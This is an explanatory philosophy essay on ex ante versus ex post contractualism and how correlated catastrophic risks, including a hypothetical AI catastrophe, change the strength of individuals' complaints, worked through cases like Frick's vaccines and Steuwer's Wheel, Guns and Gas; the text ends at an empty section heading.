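# Ex post contractualism and correlated catastrophic risk

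## How can someone complain of a risk when nobody knows who will be harmed?

Contractualism is a moral theory about what people owe to one another. T. M. Scanlon gave it its best-known form in a 1982 essay and the 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*. On his account, an act is wrong if every principle permitting it could reasonably be rejected by someone on their own behalf. Ex post contractualism measures people's objections by the harms they would end up with, whoever those people turn out to be, while ex ante contractualism measures them by the prospects the act gives each person beforehand.

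The two versions agree when everyone knows what an act will do, and disagree about risk. How much they disagree depends on whether people's risks are correlated. If a million people each run a small independent risk of death, so that one person's death doesn't change anyone else's chance of dying, some of them will almost certainly die. But if they would all die or all survive together, as might happen in some catastrophes caused by artificial intelligence, a small risk to each of them means that probably nobody will die. Philosophers developed the ex post view using cases where somebody is sure to suffer, so those cases come first.

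### One person at a time

Scanlon partly regrets the theory's name because it suggests that morality rests on a bargain. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) explains that he bases morality on the reasons individuals have for accepting or rejecting principles. A principle, in his sense, is a claim that certain considerations are reason enough to act in a certain way under certain conditions. To test an act, we take a principle that would allow it and ask what objections each affected person could raise to that principle.

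A person's complaint is the objection they can raise against a principle, and its strength is the size of the burden the principle would place on them. Having a complaint is not enough to make rejecting the principle reasonable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* entry, which Elizabeth Ashford co-wrote, a reasonable person withdraws the objection if every alternative would put a greater burden on somebody else. The test therefore compares people in pairs, and a principle fails when one person's complaint against it is stronger than anybody's complaint against some alternative.

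Contractualism does not let anyone object on behalf of a group. This rules out aggregation, which means adding up different people's complaints so that many weak ones can outweigh a strong one. Contractualism is a rival to utilitarianism largely because of this ban, since utilitarianism sums everyone's gains and losses.

Scanlon's best-known illustration is the Transmitter Room, which Bertram (2006) reproduces in *Philosophers and the World Cup*. Electrical equipment at a television station has fallen on Jones's arm. It has mashed his hand and is giving him extremely painful shocks. His colleagues cannot free him without turning off the transmitter for fifteen minutes, which would interrupt a World Cup match with a large audience. The match has an hour left, and Jones's injury will not get worse if he waits. Scanlon argues that they should rescue Jones at once, however large the audience,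 because no single viewer would lose anything remotely comparable to what Jones is suffering. Bertram, writing during the 2006 tournament, thought the example failed as an appeal to common conviction, but most contributors to the debate about risk take Scanlon's verdict as given.

The ban on combining complaints causes problems even where there is no risk. Suppose a lifeboat can reach either a rock with five swimmers on it or a rock with one. All six complaints are equal, and the five cannot pool theirs. Scanlon proposed that the larger number should break the tie, because tossing a coin would treat the extra people on the first rock as if they were not there. A tie-breaker does not help when one person faces death and a hundred others each face the loss of a limb, because their complaints are not equal. *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation* (Zhang 2024) quotes Scanlon's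 later remark that the pages on aggregation seemed to him the least satisfactory part of his book.

### Two measures of a complaint

In the Transmitter Room, everybody knows what will happen to whom, which is rare in real choices. Even someone who points a gun at another person and pulls the trigger is only very likely to hurt them, since the gun may misfire. A theory that covered only harms that are certain to happen would therefore apply to almost no real choices.

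Ex ante contractualism measures a person's complaint by multiplying the harm they might suffer by their chance of suffering it, so a one-in-a-thousand risk of death grounds a complaint a thousandth as strong as certain death would. Under ex post contractualism, each person complains as if they knew how they will actually fare. Barbara Fried points out in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that the Latin labels mislead, because both versions advise an agent who has not yet acted. The difference is that the ex post theorist lets the complaining parties "peek ahead" at their outcomes.

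The debate now centres on an example from Johann Frick's *Contractualism and social risk* (2015). A virus will kill one million children unless a government produces a vaccine, and it can produce only one. Vaccine 1 saves every child but leaves each with a permanently paralysed leg. Vaccine 2 gives each child, independently, a 999 in 1,000 chance of surviving unharmed and a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting no protection and dying. Vaccine 3 leaves 999,000 children unharmed but does nothing for the other 1,000 because of a quirk in their genes, and the government already knows their names.

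Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, uses an illustrative scale on which a life in full health scores 10, a life with one paralysed leg scores 8, and death scores 0. If full health is the baseline, the strongest possible complaint is 10 for death and 2 for a paralysed leg.

| Vaccine | Expected deaths | Strongest ex ante complaint | Strongest ex post complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: every child loses the use of a leg | 0 | 2 | 2 |
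| 2: each child has a 1 in 1,000 risk | 1,000 | 0.01 | 10 |
| 3: 1,000 named children die | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |

An ex ante contractualist goes for the smallest number in the third column and so picks Vaccine 2, with Vaccine 1 next and Vaccine 3 last. An ex post contractualist reads the fourth column, picks Vaccine 1, and has no evident reason to prefer either of the others. (If Vaccine 1 was the alternative, a child who dies has lost a life worth 8, since full health was never on offer. Rüger makes this correction to Frick. It leaves the order as it was.)

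The ex post contractualist's claim that Vaccine 2 will kill some child is as safe as any empirical claim can be. The chance that it kills nobody is 0.999 to the power of one million, which is less than one in 10 to the power of 434. The number of deaths will almost certainly fall within a hundred or so of 1,000.

Most people, including Frick, think the government should produce Vaccine 2. *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (Suikkanen 2019) notes that we already accept immunisation against serious but non-fatal diseases when we know that the injection may kill a few children. Frick adds that anyone would choose Vaccine 2 for a single child considered alone. The ex ante view looks clearly better in this case, but it faces problems when we ask why knowing which child will be harmed should matter so much.

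### Why the unknown victim may have a full complaint

Sophia Reibetanz gave the classic defence of the ex post reading in her 1998 paper *Contractualism and Aggregation*. In her main example, which Suikkanen quotes in full, a war has just ended and a hundred labourers are about to till a field that contains one unexploded mine. One of them is certain to hit it, and they will work far enough apart that it can injure only one of them. You own the only mine detector and know how to use it, but you are weak and the weather is bad, so going out will give you pneumonia. The injury from the mine is ten times as bad as the pneumonia.

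Suppose the pneumonia is a loss of 1 and the injury is a loss of 10. On the ex ante view, each labourer has a 1 percent chance of injury and so a complaint of 0.1. Your complaint is 1, which is larger, so you may stay in bed. On the ex post view, one labourer has a complaint of 10, which is larger than yours, so you must go.

Her argument for the second answer turns on what exactly we are ignorant of. We know that the injury will happen and how bad it will be. We lack only a name, and a name has no bearing on how much anyone suffers. If we knew that the luckless labourer was the third from the left, nobody would think the pneumonia a good enough excuse. Learning where he stands would not make his injury any worse, so his complaint must already have had its full weight. (Where the harm may not occur at all, Reibetanz did allow a discount.)

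Jay Zameska (2025) makes a similar argument in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, based on the structure of the theory. Scanlon has us reason about standpoints, generic positions such as "a person whom this policy injures", because we rarely know everyone our conduct will affect. A standpoint matters morally only because it represents an actual person. When we know that somebody occupies it, we owe that person a justification just as much as if we knew who they were.

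Rüger uses the same thought against Frick, altering the third vaccine case. Suppose that doctors have tested all the children and found exactly 1,000 for whom the vaccine will not work, but a computer failure then erases the link between results and names. Each child now faces a 1 in 1,000 risk as far as anyone can tell, so the ex ante complaint against the vaccine falls from 10 to 0.01, and a policy that Frick's view had forbidden becomes permissible. Yet the vaccine is the same, and the virus will still kill the same children. Rüger finds it incredible that losing the names could make this difference. He also asks whether, if technicians later restored the database, the government should switch to a rival vaccine that fails a different 1,000 children. Switching would only run a second lottery, favouring some children at the expense of others.

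Frick discusses a related case in which a test could identify the doomed children but would be very expensive. He thinks the government may go ahead without the test. It can tell each child that, given what it could learn within fair limits on spending, the vaccine was very likely to help them. This is a real justification, and doctors often give parents a similar one. But it depends on not knowing which child is being addressed. The 1,000 doomed children could reply that the vaccine was never going to help them.

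Rüger has another case, with a more damaging result. A villain has put twenty-six hostages in glass boxes, one of ordinary glass and twenty-five of extra-heavy glass. You must choose whether he fires at the ordinary box, killing the person in it, or at the other twenty-five. The heavy glass would deflect the bullets but crack, and the debris would disfigure each hostage and lower their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, every contractualist says you should save her, because her loss of 10 is weighed against separate losses of 0.5. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the ordinary one. Each then has an expected loss of 10/26, or about 0.38, if the villain fires at the ordinary box, and 25/26 of 0.5, or about 0.48, if he fires at the others. On the ex ante view, you should now let him kill the person in the ordinary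 box, because that gives each hostage the smaller expected loss.

When everybody faces the same odds, each person's expected loss is the total loss divided by the number of people, so minimizing each person's expected loss means choosing the smaller total. Twenty-five scars, at a loss of 0.5 each, total 12.5, which is more than the 10 lost in one death, and dividing both figures by twenty-six does not change which is larger. Fried had already written that an ex ante perspective leads back to "an aggregative solution by a different route". Contractualism's defenders value it for not letting the viewers' pleasure outweigh Jones's agony, yet here it lets twenty-five scars outweigh a death because nobody knows who will suffer which.

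### Dust and Wheel

The hostages and the children in Frick's second case face equal risks. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, sets out a series of cases devised by Michael Otsuka in which one side faces a certain loss and the other a tiny risk.

In Dust, a comet is bringing a pathogen towards the American Midwest that will kill millions. The government can stop it in two ways. One releases a hazard over Florida that will cause Bob Johnson, a resident of Boca Raton, to lose a leg, and nobody can evacuate him in time. The other releases a cloud of dust over California, where forty million people live. The dust will kill exactly one of them, a person with a certain genetic predisposition, and no one knows who that is.

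Otsuka thinks the government should choose Florida, and it is hard to disagree, because a death is worse than a lost leg. But each Californian has only a one in forty million chance of being the victim, and people often take similar risks when they cook with gas or cross a road. If we discount complaints by that chance, the strongest complaint in California is one forty-millionth as strong as a complaint against death, and Bob's complaint about losing a leg is far stronger. Adding the forty million discounted complaints together would equal a full complaint against death, but a contractualist who adds complaints here has no good reason not to add them in the Transmitter Room.

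Otsuka argues that the two cases differ because in Dust the sum corresponds to a harm that one person suffers. Some Californian will suffer the whole death, whereas no football viewer suffers the entire audience's combined disappointment. That Californian's complaint outweighs Bob's in a one-to-one comparison, without being added to anyone else's. In *Risking Life and Limb*, Otsuka turns this into a rule that we should discount a complaint by the chance that someone will suffer the harm, not by any particular individual's chance of suffering it. In Dust someone is certain to die, so the complaint is not discounted.

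Steuwer accepts the verdict but denies that it favours the ex post view. The Californian with the predisposition is already a particular person when the government decides, and she will be the same person however things turn out. At that point, the dust is certain to kill her. An ex ante theory can take account of this if it uses objective probabilities, which depend on how the world actually is, instead of probabilities that depend on what officials know. Steuwer calls this position objective ex ante contractualism. It also gives ex ante theorists an answer to Rüger's wiped database, but Frick cannot use that answer because he treats all the probabilities in his cases as matters of knowledge. Rüger doubts that objective probabilities of the required kind exist.

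In Wheel, the California option works differently. A gigantic roulette wheel in the sky will spin over the state and release a ball that kills exactly one person. The spin is truly random, so nothing about the world beforehand settles where the ball will land. It is therefore not already true of any particular Californian that she will die. "The person whom the ball hits" picks out different people in different possible outcomes. Otsuka would still have Bob lose his leg. He argues that it makes no difference whether anyone could say, even in principle, who the victim would have been. Steuwer disagrees and holds that the government may choose California.

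Both positions face a difficulty. Steuwer has to say that two hazards call for opposite decisions because of a fact about physics, even though they look the same to the officials in charge and each is sure to kill exactly one stranger out of forty million. Otsuka has to say whose complaint defeats Bob's. Contractualism is supposed to rest on what particular people can say for themselves, and at the moment of choice nobody in California can truthfully say that the wheel makes their own death certain. Otsuka's side can reply that the victim will be an actual person, with as much claim to respect as Bob, and that the government knows this before the wheel spins. That reply seems enough to show that the complaint is real, but the two camps disagree about whether it shows that the complaint has its full strength before the spin.

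On Rüger's scale, Vaccine 1 does a harm of 2 to each of a million children, for a total of 2,000,000, while the expected total for Vaccine 2 is 10,000. If Bob's leg also counts for 2, the total is 2 for Florida and 10 for California. Common judgement favours Vaccine 2 and Florida, which have the smaller totals. Frick's ex ante view gets the vaccines right and Dust wrong, and the ex post view does the reverse. Utilitarianism gets both right, but it also implies that Jones should be left under the equipment if the audience is large enough.

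### Aeroplanes, bridges and Scanlon's change of mind

Scanlon began firmly on the ex post side. Fried traces this to the 1982 essay, which imagines a principle that a self-interested person would choose if they had an equal chance of being anybody. Scanlon wrote that those who fare worst under it, "the Losers", may still have good grounds to object if some alternative would leave nobody nearly so badly off. The 1998 book kept this view and gave a reason for it. A rule that drafted a few people at random for painful and dangerous medical experiments might improve everyone's prospects in advance, because each person would probably gain from the research and escape the draft. Nobody would have an ex ante complaint against such a rule, but Scanlon thought that the people subjected to the experiments plainly had a complaint.

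Scanlon endorsed a principle requiring a slight or moderate sacrifice to prevent something very bad from happening to another person. Elizabeth Ashford (2003) argues in *The demandingness of Scanlon's contractualism* that the same reasoning supports a principle requiring a great sacrifice, such as most of one's income, since a person facing an agonising death would still bear a much larger burden. Her criticism is that contractualism would stay exceedingly demanding in any state of the world we could realistically bring about, whereas a plausible utilitarianism would demand less as conditions improved. She does not object to its being so demanding now, when so many people are in desperate need. Scanlon has since conceded much of this. He writes that comparing one person's reasons directly with another's pushes the theory towards maximal demands on agents, and he counts this among its unsolved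 problems.

Risk is one reason why the demands might never end. Even a society without famine would fly aeroplanes and build bridges, and over the years some innocent person would die under falling debris or in a collapsed excavation. Ashford and several later critics infer that the ex post view would forbid aviation and construction outright, because the victim can complain of death and everyone else only of slower journeys. Fried extends the objection to virtually every principle that permits useful activity. Scanlon originally replied that an activity is permissible if those who carry it out take reasonable precautions. But a person who dies despite those precautions could have lived under stricter ones, and it is hard to explain why the chosen level was reasonable without implicitly adding up the benefits to everyone else. An ex ante contractualist can defend these activities more easily,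 because nearly everyone can expect to gain more from bridges than they risk. Even that defence does not cover everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an Amish farmer who lives under a flight path and wants nothing that aeroplanes bring.

In *Reply to Zofia Stemplowska* (2013), Scanlon departs from his earlier work and holds that a risk of harm should sometimes count on an ex ante basis. Rüger reports that Scanlon credited an early version of Frick's article, which was published in 2015. Scanlon moved towards Frick's position without fully adopting it. Frick describes the ex post view carefully in order to reject it, so writers who cite him as its source should not mistake him for a supporter. Rahul Kumar and Aaron James also take the ex ante side. Reibetanz and Otsuka defend ex post views, and Rüger defends an amended version. Suikkanen looks for a middle position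 that counts both the harms people actually suffer and the risks they face.

### Who is certain to die?

According to Frick, the ex post view misses the difference between Vaccine 2, where "we know that someone will die", and Vaccine 3, where "there is someone whom we know will die". The two statements are easy to confuse because they differ only in the order of their parts.

The claim that there is a particular person whose probability of dying is 1 differs from the claim that the probability of at least one death is 1. Both are true in Vaccine 3. In Wheel, only the second is true, and Vaccine 2 is the same except for a negligible chance that every child survives. In Dust, whether the first claim is true depends on what it means for a death to be certain, because there is a person who is sure to die, but nobody can name that person.

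"Nobody is certain to die" can therefore mislead. Literally, it means that no particular person is certain to die, which is true in Wheel even though the ball is certain to kill someone. But a listener may well take it to mean that perhaps nobody will die, which is false in Wheel.

Ex ante contractualists judge a risk by how likely each particular person is to suffer. The argument for giving an unidentified victim a full complaint relies instead on the near certainty that someone will suffer. The aviation objection relies on this too, since it has force only because some death is practically inevitable in a large enough population.

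In a variant of Vaccine 2, all the doses come from a single batch, which works for everyone with probability 999 in 1,000 and otherwise works for no one. This risk is perfectly correlated, meaning that either everyone exposed dies or nobody does. The expected number of deaths is still 1,000, and each child still has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, so every ex ante complaint is as strong as before. But the probability that anyone dies falls from almost 1 to 1 in 1,000, whereas in Reibetanz's field one labourer was certain to be injured.

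## How does correlation change the complaints that can be foreseen?

To compare Wheel, which is certain to produce a victim, with the single batch of vaccine, which will probably produce none, we need a way to state complaints when even the number of victims is uncertain. Steuwer offers one and applies it to two other ways of stopping the comet's pathogen, which he calls Guns and Gas. His own view is ex ante, but he develops this method to put the ex post view in its best form before criticizing it.

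### Forty million guns

In Guns, the government can shoot down the comet with an automated weapons system that also points a gun at each of California's forty million residents. A randomizer gives each gun an independent one in forty million chance of firing and killing its target. Every Californian runs the same risk as in Wheel, but the guns might kill nobody, two people, or in principle the whole state.

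Each of the forty million guns has a 1 in 40 million chance of firing, and nobody dies if none of them fires. If the guns fire independently, the probability that none fires is (1 − 1/40,000,000)^40,000,000, or about 0.368. The chance of at least one death is therefore about 63 percent.

Exactly one person dies if one gun fires and the rest don't. Any of the forty million guns could be the one that fires, and each has a one in forty million chance of firing, so the two factors cancel and the probability is again 0.368. For exactly two deaths, there are about half of forty million squared possible pairs of guns, and the chance that a given pair fires is one in forty million squared, so the probability is half of 0.368, or 0.184. By the same reasoning, the probability of exactly three deaths is a sixth of 0.368, or 0.061.

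The chance of at least two deaths is 1 − 0.368 − 0.368, or about 26 percent. Subtracting another 0.184 leaves about 8 percent for at least three. The chances then fall quickly, to about one in nine million for ten or more deaths.

### Complaints by place

No particular Californian can complain of more than a one-in-forty-million risk, and there may turn out to be no victim. Steuwer addresses this by ranking everyone affected in each possible outcome, from the strongest complaint to the weakest, with a further rule to separate people who fare equally. "The worst-off Californian" then means whoever ranks first in a given outcome, "the second worst-off Californian" means whoever ranks second, and so on. Different people hold the same rank in different outcomes. A ranked complaint is the complaint that belongs to a rank, whoever holds it.

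Ex post discounting then reduces each ranked complaint in proportion to the chance that the person at that rank is unharmed. In Guns, there is a 37 percent chance that even the worst-off Californian survives, so that rank has 63 percent of a full complaint against death. The second worst-off Californian dies only if at least two people die, so that rank has 26 percent of a full complaint.

Let N be the number of deaths. Under these definitions, the person in place k dies exactly when at least k people die. If we measure complaints as fractions of a complaint against certain death, the ranked complaint at place k has strength P(N≥k), the probability that at least k people die. For a lesser harm, we would multiply this probability by the harm's size relative to death.

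In Gas, the last of the three cases, the government releases a gas that will drift to California. There, by a truly random process, it has a one in forty million chance of reacting with another substance and becoming toxic. If it does, all Californians die. Otherwise it does no harm.

| Place in the ranking | Wheel | Guns | Gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-off | 1 | 0.632 | 1 in 40 million |
| Second worst-off | 0 | 0.264 | 1 in 40 million |
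| Third | 0 | 0.080 | 1 in 40 million |
| Fourth | 0 | 0.019 | 1 in 40 million |
| Fifth | 0 | 0.004 | 1 in 40 million |
| Tenth | 0 | 1 in 9 million | 1 in 40 million |
| Last | 0 | practically 0 | 1 in 40 million |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On Rüger's scale, where losing a leg gives Bob Johnson a complaint of 2, the worst-off Californian has a complaint of 10 in Wheel, about 6.3 in Guns and 0.00000025 in Gas. If we compare individual complaints in pairs, the government may release the gas to save Bob's leg, but it may not use the wheel or the guns. On these figures, ex post contractualism with discounting is lenient, meaning that it permits a correlated risk although it would forbid independent risks with the same expected number of deaths.

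### One total, differently spread

The totals in the last row of the table are equal because the ranked complaints always add up to the expected number of deaths. If three people die in some outcome of Guns, they fill the first three places, so that outcome adds its probability to three ranked complaints. Each outcome therefore contributes its probability multiplied by its number of deaths, which is also its contribution to the expected number of deaths. In symbols, P(N≥1) + P(N≥2) + P(N≥3) + … = E(N), where N is the number of deaths.

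The expected number of deaths is also the sum of everybody's individual risks, however those risks depend on one another. Forty million risks of one in forty million add up to one expected death in all three cases. So the ranked complaints that an ex post theorist counts have the same total as the individual complaints that an ex ante theorist counts. As long as each person's own risk stays the same, correlation changes only how many ranked complaints that total is divided among.

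In Wheel, the first complaint accounts for the whole total. In Guns, the first three account for most of it, while in Gas it is spread evenly over all forty million. From the eleventh place onwards, the complaints in Gas are stronger than those in Guns, though both are minute. The cases are equivalent under an aggregative theory, but a theory that compares complaints one at a time focuses on the strongest complaints, which differ enormously between the cases.

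Steuwer points out that in Gas it doesn't matter whether we consider particular people or positions in the ranking. If anybody dies, everybody dies, so the worst-off Californian dies in the same circumstances as any particular Californian. Each has a complaint based on a one-in-forty-million chance of death. An ex post theorist who looks ahead at the outcomes of Wheel always finds one person who has lost everything for the sake of Bob's leg. In Gas, the theorist almost always finds nobody harmed, and otherwise finds the whole state dead.

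### Why places and not states of the world?

The difference between Wheel and Gas depends on sorting complaints by place. In his doctoral thesis, *One-by-One*, Steuwer (2020) considers an alternative from Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve that ties each complaint to a single state of the world, meaning one complete way things might turn out. In their example, two children, Adam and Bill, will go blind without treatment. One treatment would leave both with poor but useful sight. Another would give one of them good sight and leave the other worse off than the first treatment would, but nobody knows which child would get the good sight. If it is Adam, Bill has a strong complaint against the risky treatment, and vice versa. So we can know that someone's complaint favours the safer treatment without knowing whose.

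In Wheel, this method gives forty million possible states, one for each person the ball might hit. In each state, one person has a complaint against death. If we discount that complaint by the probability of its state, it has one forty-millionth of its full strength, as in Gas. If we don't discount it, Gas also contains full complaints against death, and so does any activity that could conceivably kill someone. Neither version distinguishes Wheel from Gas. The ranking does because it puts the victims from all forty million states in the same place, where their chances add up to certainty.

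Steuwer objects that comparing only the strongest complaint from each state would let a single state settle the decision, which looks more like avoiding the worst case than respecting each person's standpoint. He then tries partial aggregation, the view that complaints may be added up only if each is strong enough, relative to the complaint it competes with, to count as relevant. On one version, we would test complaints for relevance within each state, discount those that pass, and add them up across states.

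His counterexample concerns a trapped miner called Anne. We can either rescue her or use the money to relieve the sore throats of a vast number of people. There is a very small chance that she is already dead, in which case a rescue would achieve nothing. In the state where Anne is alive, her complaint makes the sore throats irrelevant. But in the unlikely state where she is dead, there is no stronger complaint, so the sore throats are relevant. If there are enough sufferers, their heavily discounted complaints add up to more than Anne's, and we have to leave her in the mine because of a remote possibility that she is dead.

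The ranking avoids this result. Anne's complaint is slightly weaker because she may be dead, but it is still far stronger than a complaint about a sore throat, and there is no separate state in which the sufferers' complaints are unopposed.

### Between the extremes

Californians in these cases all face equal risks, and the three patterns are only examples. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017) give a more general treatment in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*. They hold each person's risk of death fixed and ask how the distribution of the number of deaths changes as the risks become more or less dependent on one another. Their paper is not about contractualism, but we can turn their distributions into ranked complaints.

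In the simplest example, one person has a 1/2 risk of death and another has a 1/4 risk. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them dies is 5/8 and the chance that both die is 1/8. If the deaths never coincide, the figures are 6/8 and 0. If they coincide as often as they can, so that the second person dies only when the first does, the figures are 4/8 and 2/8. Each pair of figures gives the ranked complaints and adds up to 3/4.

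In the last pattern, the two ranked complaints are 1/2 and 1/4, which are the two people's own risks. This extends Steuwer's observation about Gas. Whenever deaths overlap as much as the individual risks allow, the worst-off place has the highest individual risk, the second-worst-off place has the second highest, and so on. Ex ante and ex post complaints then match even when people's risks are unequal.

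Bernard and colleagues prove that, for any number of people, every possible distribution lies between two extremes. At one, deaths overlap as much as possible, as in Gas. At the other, the number of deaths varies as little as possible, as in Wheel. They call one distribution more catastrophic than another if it has the same expected number of deaths but a wider spread. In exact terms, it must give an expected value no higher for every concave function of the number of deaths. (A function is concave if each further death adds no more to it than the one before.)

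Under that definition, making a distribution more catastrophic can lower the strongest ranked complaint or leave it unchanged, but cannot raise it. This is because the strongest ranked complaint is the probability that at least one person dies, which is the expected value of a concave function that counts the first death in an outcome and ignores any others. A planner averse to catastrophes would rank Gas as the worst of the three cases, because a concave function expresses that aversion, but an ex post contractualist who looks only at the strongest complaint would find Gas the easiest to justify.

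The strongest complaint weakens as it becomes more likely that nobody dies, whatever happens to the chance that everybody dies, so it would be a mistake to sum up a pattern of risk by the latter chance. Bernard and colleagues compare two distributions for a group of three. In the first, exactly one person dies with probability 3/5 and all three die with probability 2/5. In the second, nobody dies with probability 1/5, two people die with probability 3/5, and all three die with probability 1/5. The expected number of deaths is 9/5 in both. The first distribution is twice as likely to kill the whole group, but its strongest complaint has strength 1, compared with 4/5 for the second.

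To find the ranked complaints, we need to know the whole distribution of deaths, not just how strongly each pair of risks is correlated. In another of their examples, three people have risks of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2, and no two of the risks are correlated. The chance of at least one death is 12/16, but it would be 13/16 if all three risks were fully independent. The difference arises because the three risks depend on one another in a way that can't be seen by looking at any single pair.

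### From one state to the whole world

Suppose that each of the world's roughly eight billion people has a one-in-a-million risk of death. The expected number of deaths is 8,000. If the risks are independent, the actual number will almost certainly be within a few hundred of that, and the chance that nobody dies is less than one in 10^3,474. The worst-off person's complaint is therefore almost certain, as are thousands of others. Even the person in place 7,600, counting from the worst off, has more than 99.999 percent of a full complaint against death. The strength of the complaint falls to about half at place 8,000 and to less than one in 100,000 at place 8,400.

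Now suppose that the risk is perfectly correlated, which leaves each person's own prospects unchanged. Each of the eight billion places then has a complaint of one in a million. These complaints still add up to 8,000, but the strongest is a million times weaker than before.

When risks are independent, the strongest complaint depends on how many people we count. A one-in-a-million risk has about a 1 percent chance of killing someone in a town of 10,000 and a 63 percent chance in a city of a million. In a population of ten million, at least one death is practically certain. Steuwer uses this dependence to argue against the ex post view. In his case Water, a pollutant will cost every Californian a little finger unless the authorities release a chemical that exposes each resident to an independent one-in-forty-million risk of death. The chance of at least one death is 63 percent for the whole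 state but slightly over 1 percent for Santa Barbara County, which has about 450,000 residents. One percent of a complaint against death may well be weaker than a complaint about a lost finger. Steuwer calls it absurd that the state government would then have to refuse the chemical while the county, and every other authority of that size, could release it, with the same result for everyone as a statewide release.

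The puzzle depends on the risks being independent. Suppose instead that the chemical has a one in forty million chance of killing everyone who drinks the water. The strongest complaint in both the county and the state is then against a one in forty million chance of death, because adding people to a shared risk adds complaints to the ranking without strengthening any of them.

These calculations concern acts that create a risk, but often the question is whether to reduce an existing one. Curran (2022), in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk*, applies the ranking to a country of a hundred million people who face a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal catastrophe caused by AI. A donation to research would halve the risk, to five in ten million. Curran measures each person's complaint against withholding the donation by the difference it would make. Since the catastrophe would kill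 everyone or no one, all hundred million complaints are alike, and each is discounted by 99.99995 percent. The donation saves fifty lives in expectation, but Curran observes that there is no possible outcome in which exactly fifty people die, or exactly a hundred.

If the same risks were independent, the donation would reduce the expected number of deaths from a hundred to fifty, and we could be nearly sure that it would save lives. For simplicity, Curran treats this as fifty complaints against death, though strictly there are a hundred million, discounted at different rates. In the full calculation, the donation does almost nothing for the first twenty-five places in the ranking, because at least that many people will almost certainly die anyway. But the person in place 75 is over 99 percent likely to die without the donation and less than 0.1 percent likely to die with it. There is therefore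 still a nearly full complaint in favour of the research, but it doesn't belong to the worst-off person.

### Catastrophes that kill only some people

Most disasters would kill some people but not everyone, so we need a formula that covers these cases. Suppose that a catastrophe has probability q and would kill a share s of the population, and that everyone is equally likely to be among the dead. Each person's risk of being killed is then p = qs. For example, a catastrophe that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening and would kill a tenth of humanity gives each person a risk of 1 in 100,000.

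The catastrophe fills either the first share s of the ranked places or none of them. Every place in that share has a complaint of q, and the places below it have none, so the strongest complaint is q, or p/s. (If the exact number of dead is uncertain, the complaints decrease gradually near the boundary, but the strongest is still about q as long as the catastrophe is practically certain to kill at least one person.) This follows from Steuwer's definitions, and his own cases are the two extremes, with s equal to 1 in Gas and to one person in forty million in Wheel.

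If each person in a world of eight billion faces a one-in-a-million risk of death, the expected number of deaths is 8,000. With that risk held fixed, the strongest complaint varies with the share of people the catastrophe would kill.

| Share killed | Number killed | Probability of the catastrophe, and strongest complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 8 billion | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 800 million | 1 in 100,000 |
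| 1 in 100 | 80 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 8,000 | 1 |

If expected deaths are held fixed, the strongest complaint gets weaker as a catastrophe gets deadlier. The deadlier catastrophe must be less likely, and the strongest complaint depends only on the probability that anyone dies. A disaster that is certain to kill 8,000 people gives someone a full complaint, while a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people on Earth gives nobody more than a millionth of that.

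Suppose instead that we keep the probability fixed and make the catastrophe worse. On the ex post view, a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 80 million people and a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 160 million have the same strongest complaint, 1 in 10,000. Twice as many people would have that complaint in the second case, but their number makes no difference when complaints are compared one at a time. Ex ante complaints do become stronger, because each person's risk rises from one in a million to two in a million, although they start out a hundred times weaker than the ex post complaints.

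The strongest ex post complaint is always 1/s times as strong as the ex ante one, where s is the share of the population that the catastrophe would kill. If it would kill one person in a hundred, the ex post complaint is a hundred times as strong. If it would kill half the population, the ex post complaint is twice as strong, and if it would kill everyone, the two are equal. In these cases, an ex post view is never less demanding than an ex ante view, but its extra demands shrink as the share killed grows.

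All this assumes that nothing determines in advance who would die. Suppose instead that a pandemic would kill everyone in the tenth of the population with some undetectable genetic weakness, and no one else. On Steuwer's objective ex ante view, each of those people has a complaint of q, the same as the strongest ex post complaint, while a theory based on what officials know would give everyone in the population a complaint of q/10.

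The formula also assumes that the activity can kill people only through the catastrophe. Imagine a technology with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 800 million people and, separately, a 1 in 10 chance of an accident that kills one worker. The catastrophe accounts for 80,000 expected deaths and the accident for 0.1. Yet the strongest ranked complaint has a strength of about 1 in 10, nearly all of it from the accident. Eliminating the risk of the accident would reduce that strength to 1 in 10,000 without making the 800 million any safer.

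## Can anyone complain in advance of a harm that may befall nobody?

Steuwer's ranking gives "the worst-off Californian" a small complaint even in Gas, where in all likelihood no Californian will be harmed. The ranking depends on the assumption that somebody can object beforehand to a harm that may have no victim. Ex post theorists disagree about how strong such an objection can be, and so reach opposite verdicts on Guns and Gas.

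### Whom does the government have to answer?

Steuwer illustrates the difficulty with three speeches an American president might give after choosing a measure that will kill one Californian. In the first, she addresses Charlotte Williams of Santa Barbara by name and tells her that other people's complaints outweighed hers. In the second, she addresses "the Californian with the genetic predisposition", without knowing who that is. In the third, she addresses whichever Californian turns out to die.

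Steuwer thinks the speech to the predisposed Californian is as good a justification as the speech to Williams, because each is meant for one person and adding a name and a date of birth makes no moral difference. But in Wheel, "the Californian who will die" does not yet refer to anyone in particular, so he concludes that a president who uses the phrase has not justified herself to any one person.

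Steuwer also considers Bob Johnson's side. If the government sacrifices Bob's leg instead of spinning the wheel, nobody will ever be able to tell him whose life he saved, because only a spin could have settled that. And the person the ball would hit would not have been allowed to sacrifice Bob's leg to protect herself, since her risk before the spin was so small that she would have had to bear it. Steuwer argues that she therefore cannot blame a neutral government for not protecting her. This last argument is unlikely to persuade an ex post theorist, because it relies on her risk before the spin to determine what she may do for herself, and the two sides disagree about whether that is the right measure.

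In Guns, the president's speech might turn out to have one listener, several or none. In Gas, all Californians share one fate, so she can address them by name and truthfully tell each of them that they ran a one in forty million risk. But a risk this small gives each of them very little to complain about.

### Only certain harms

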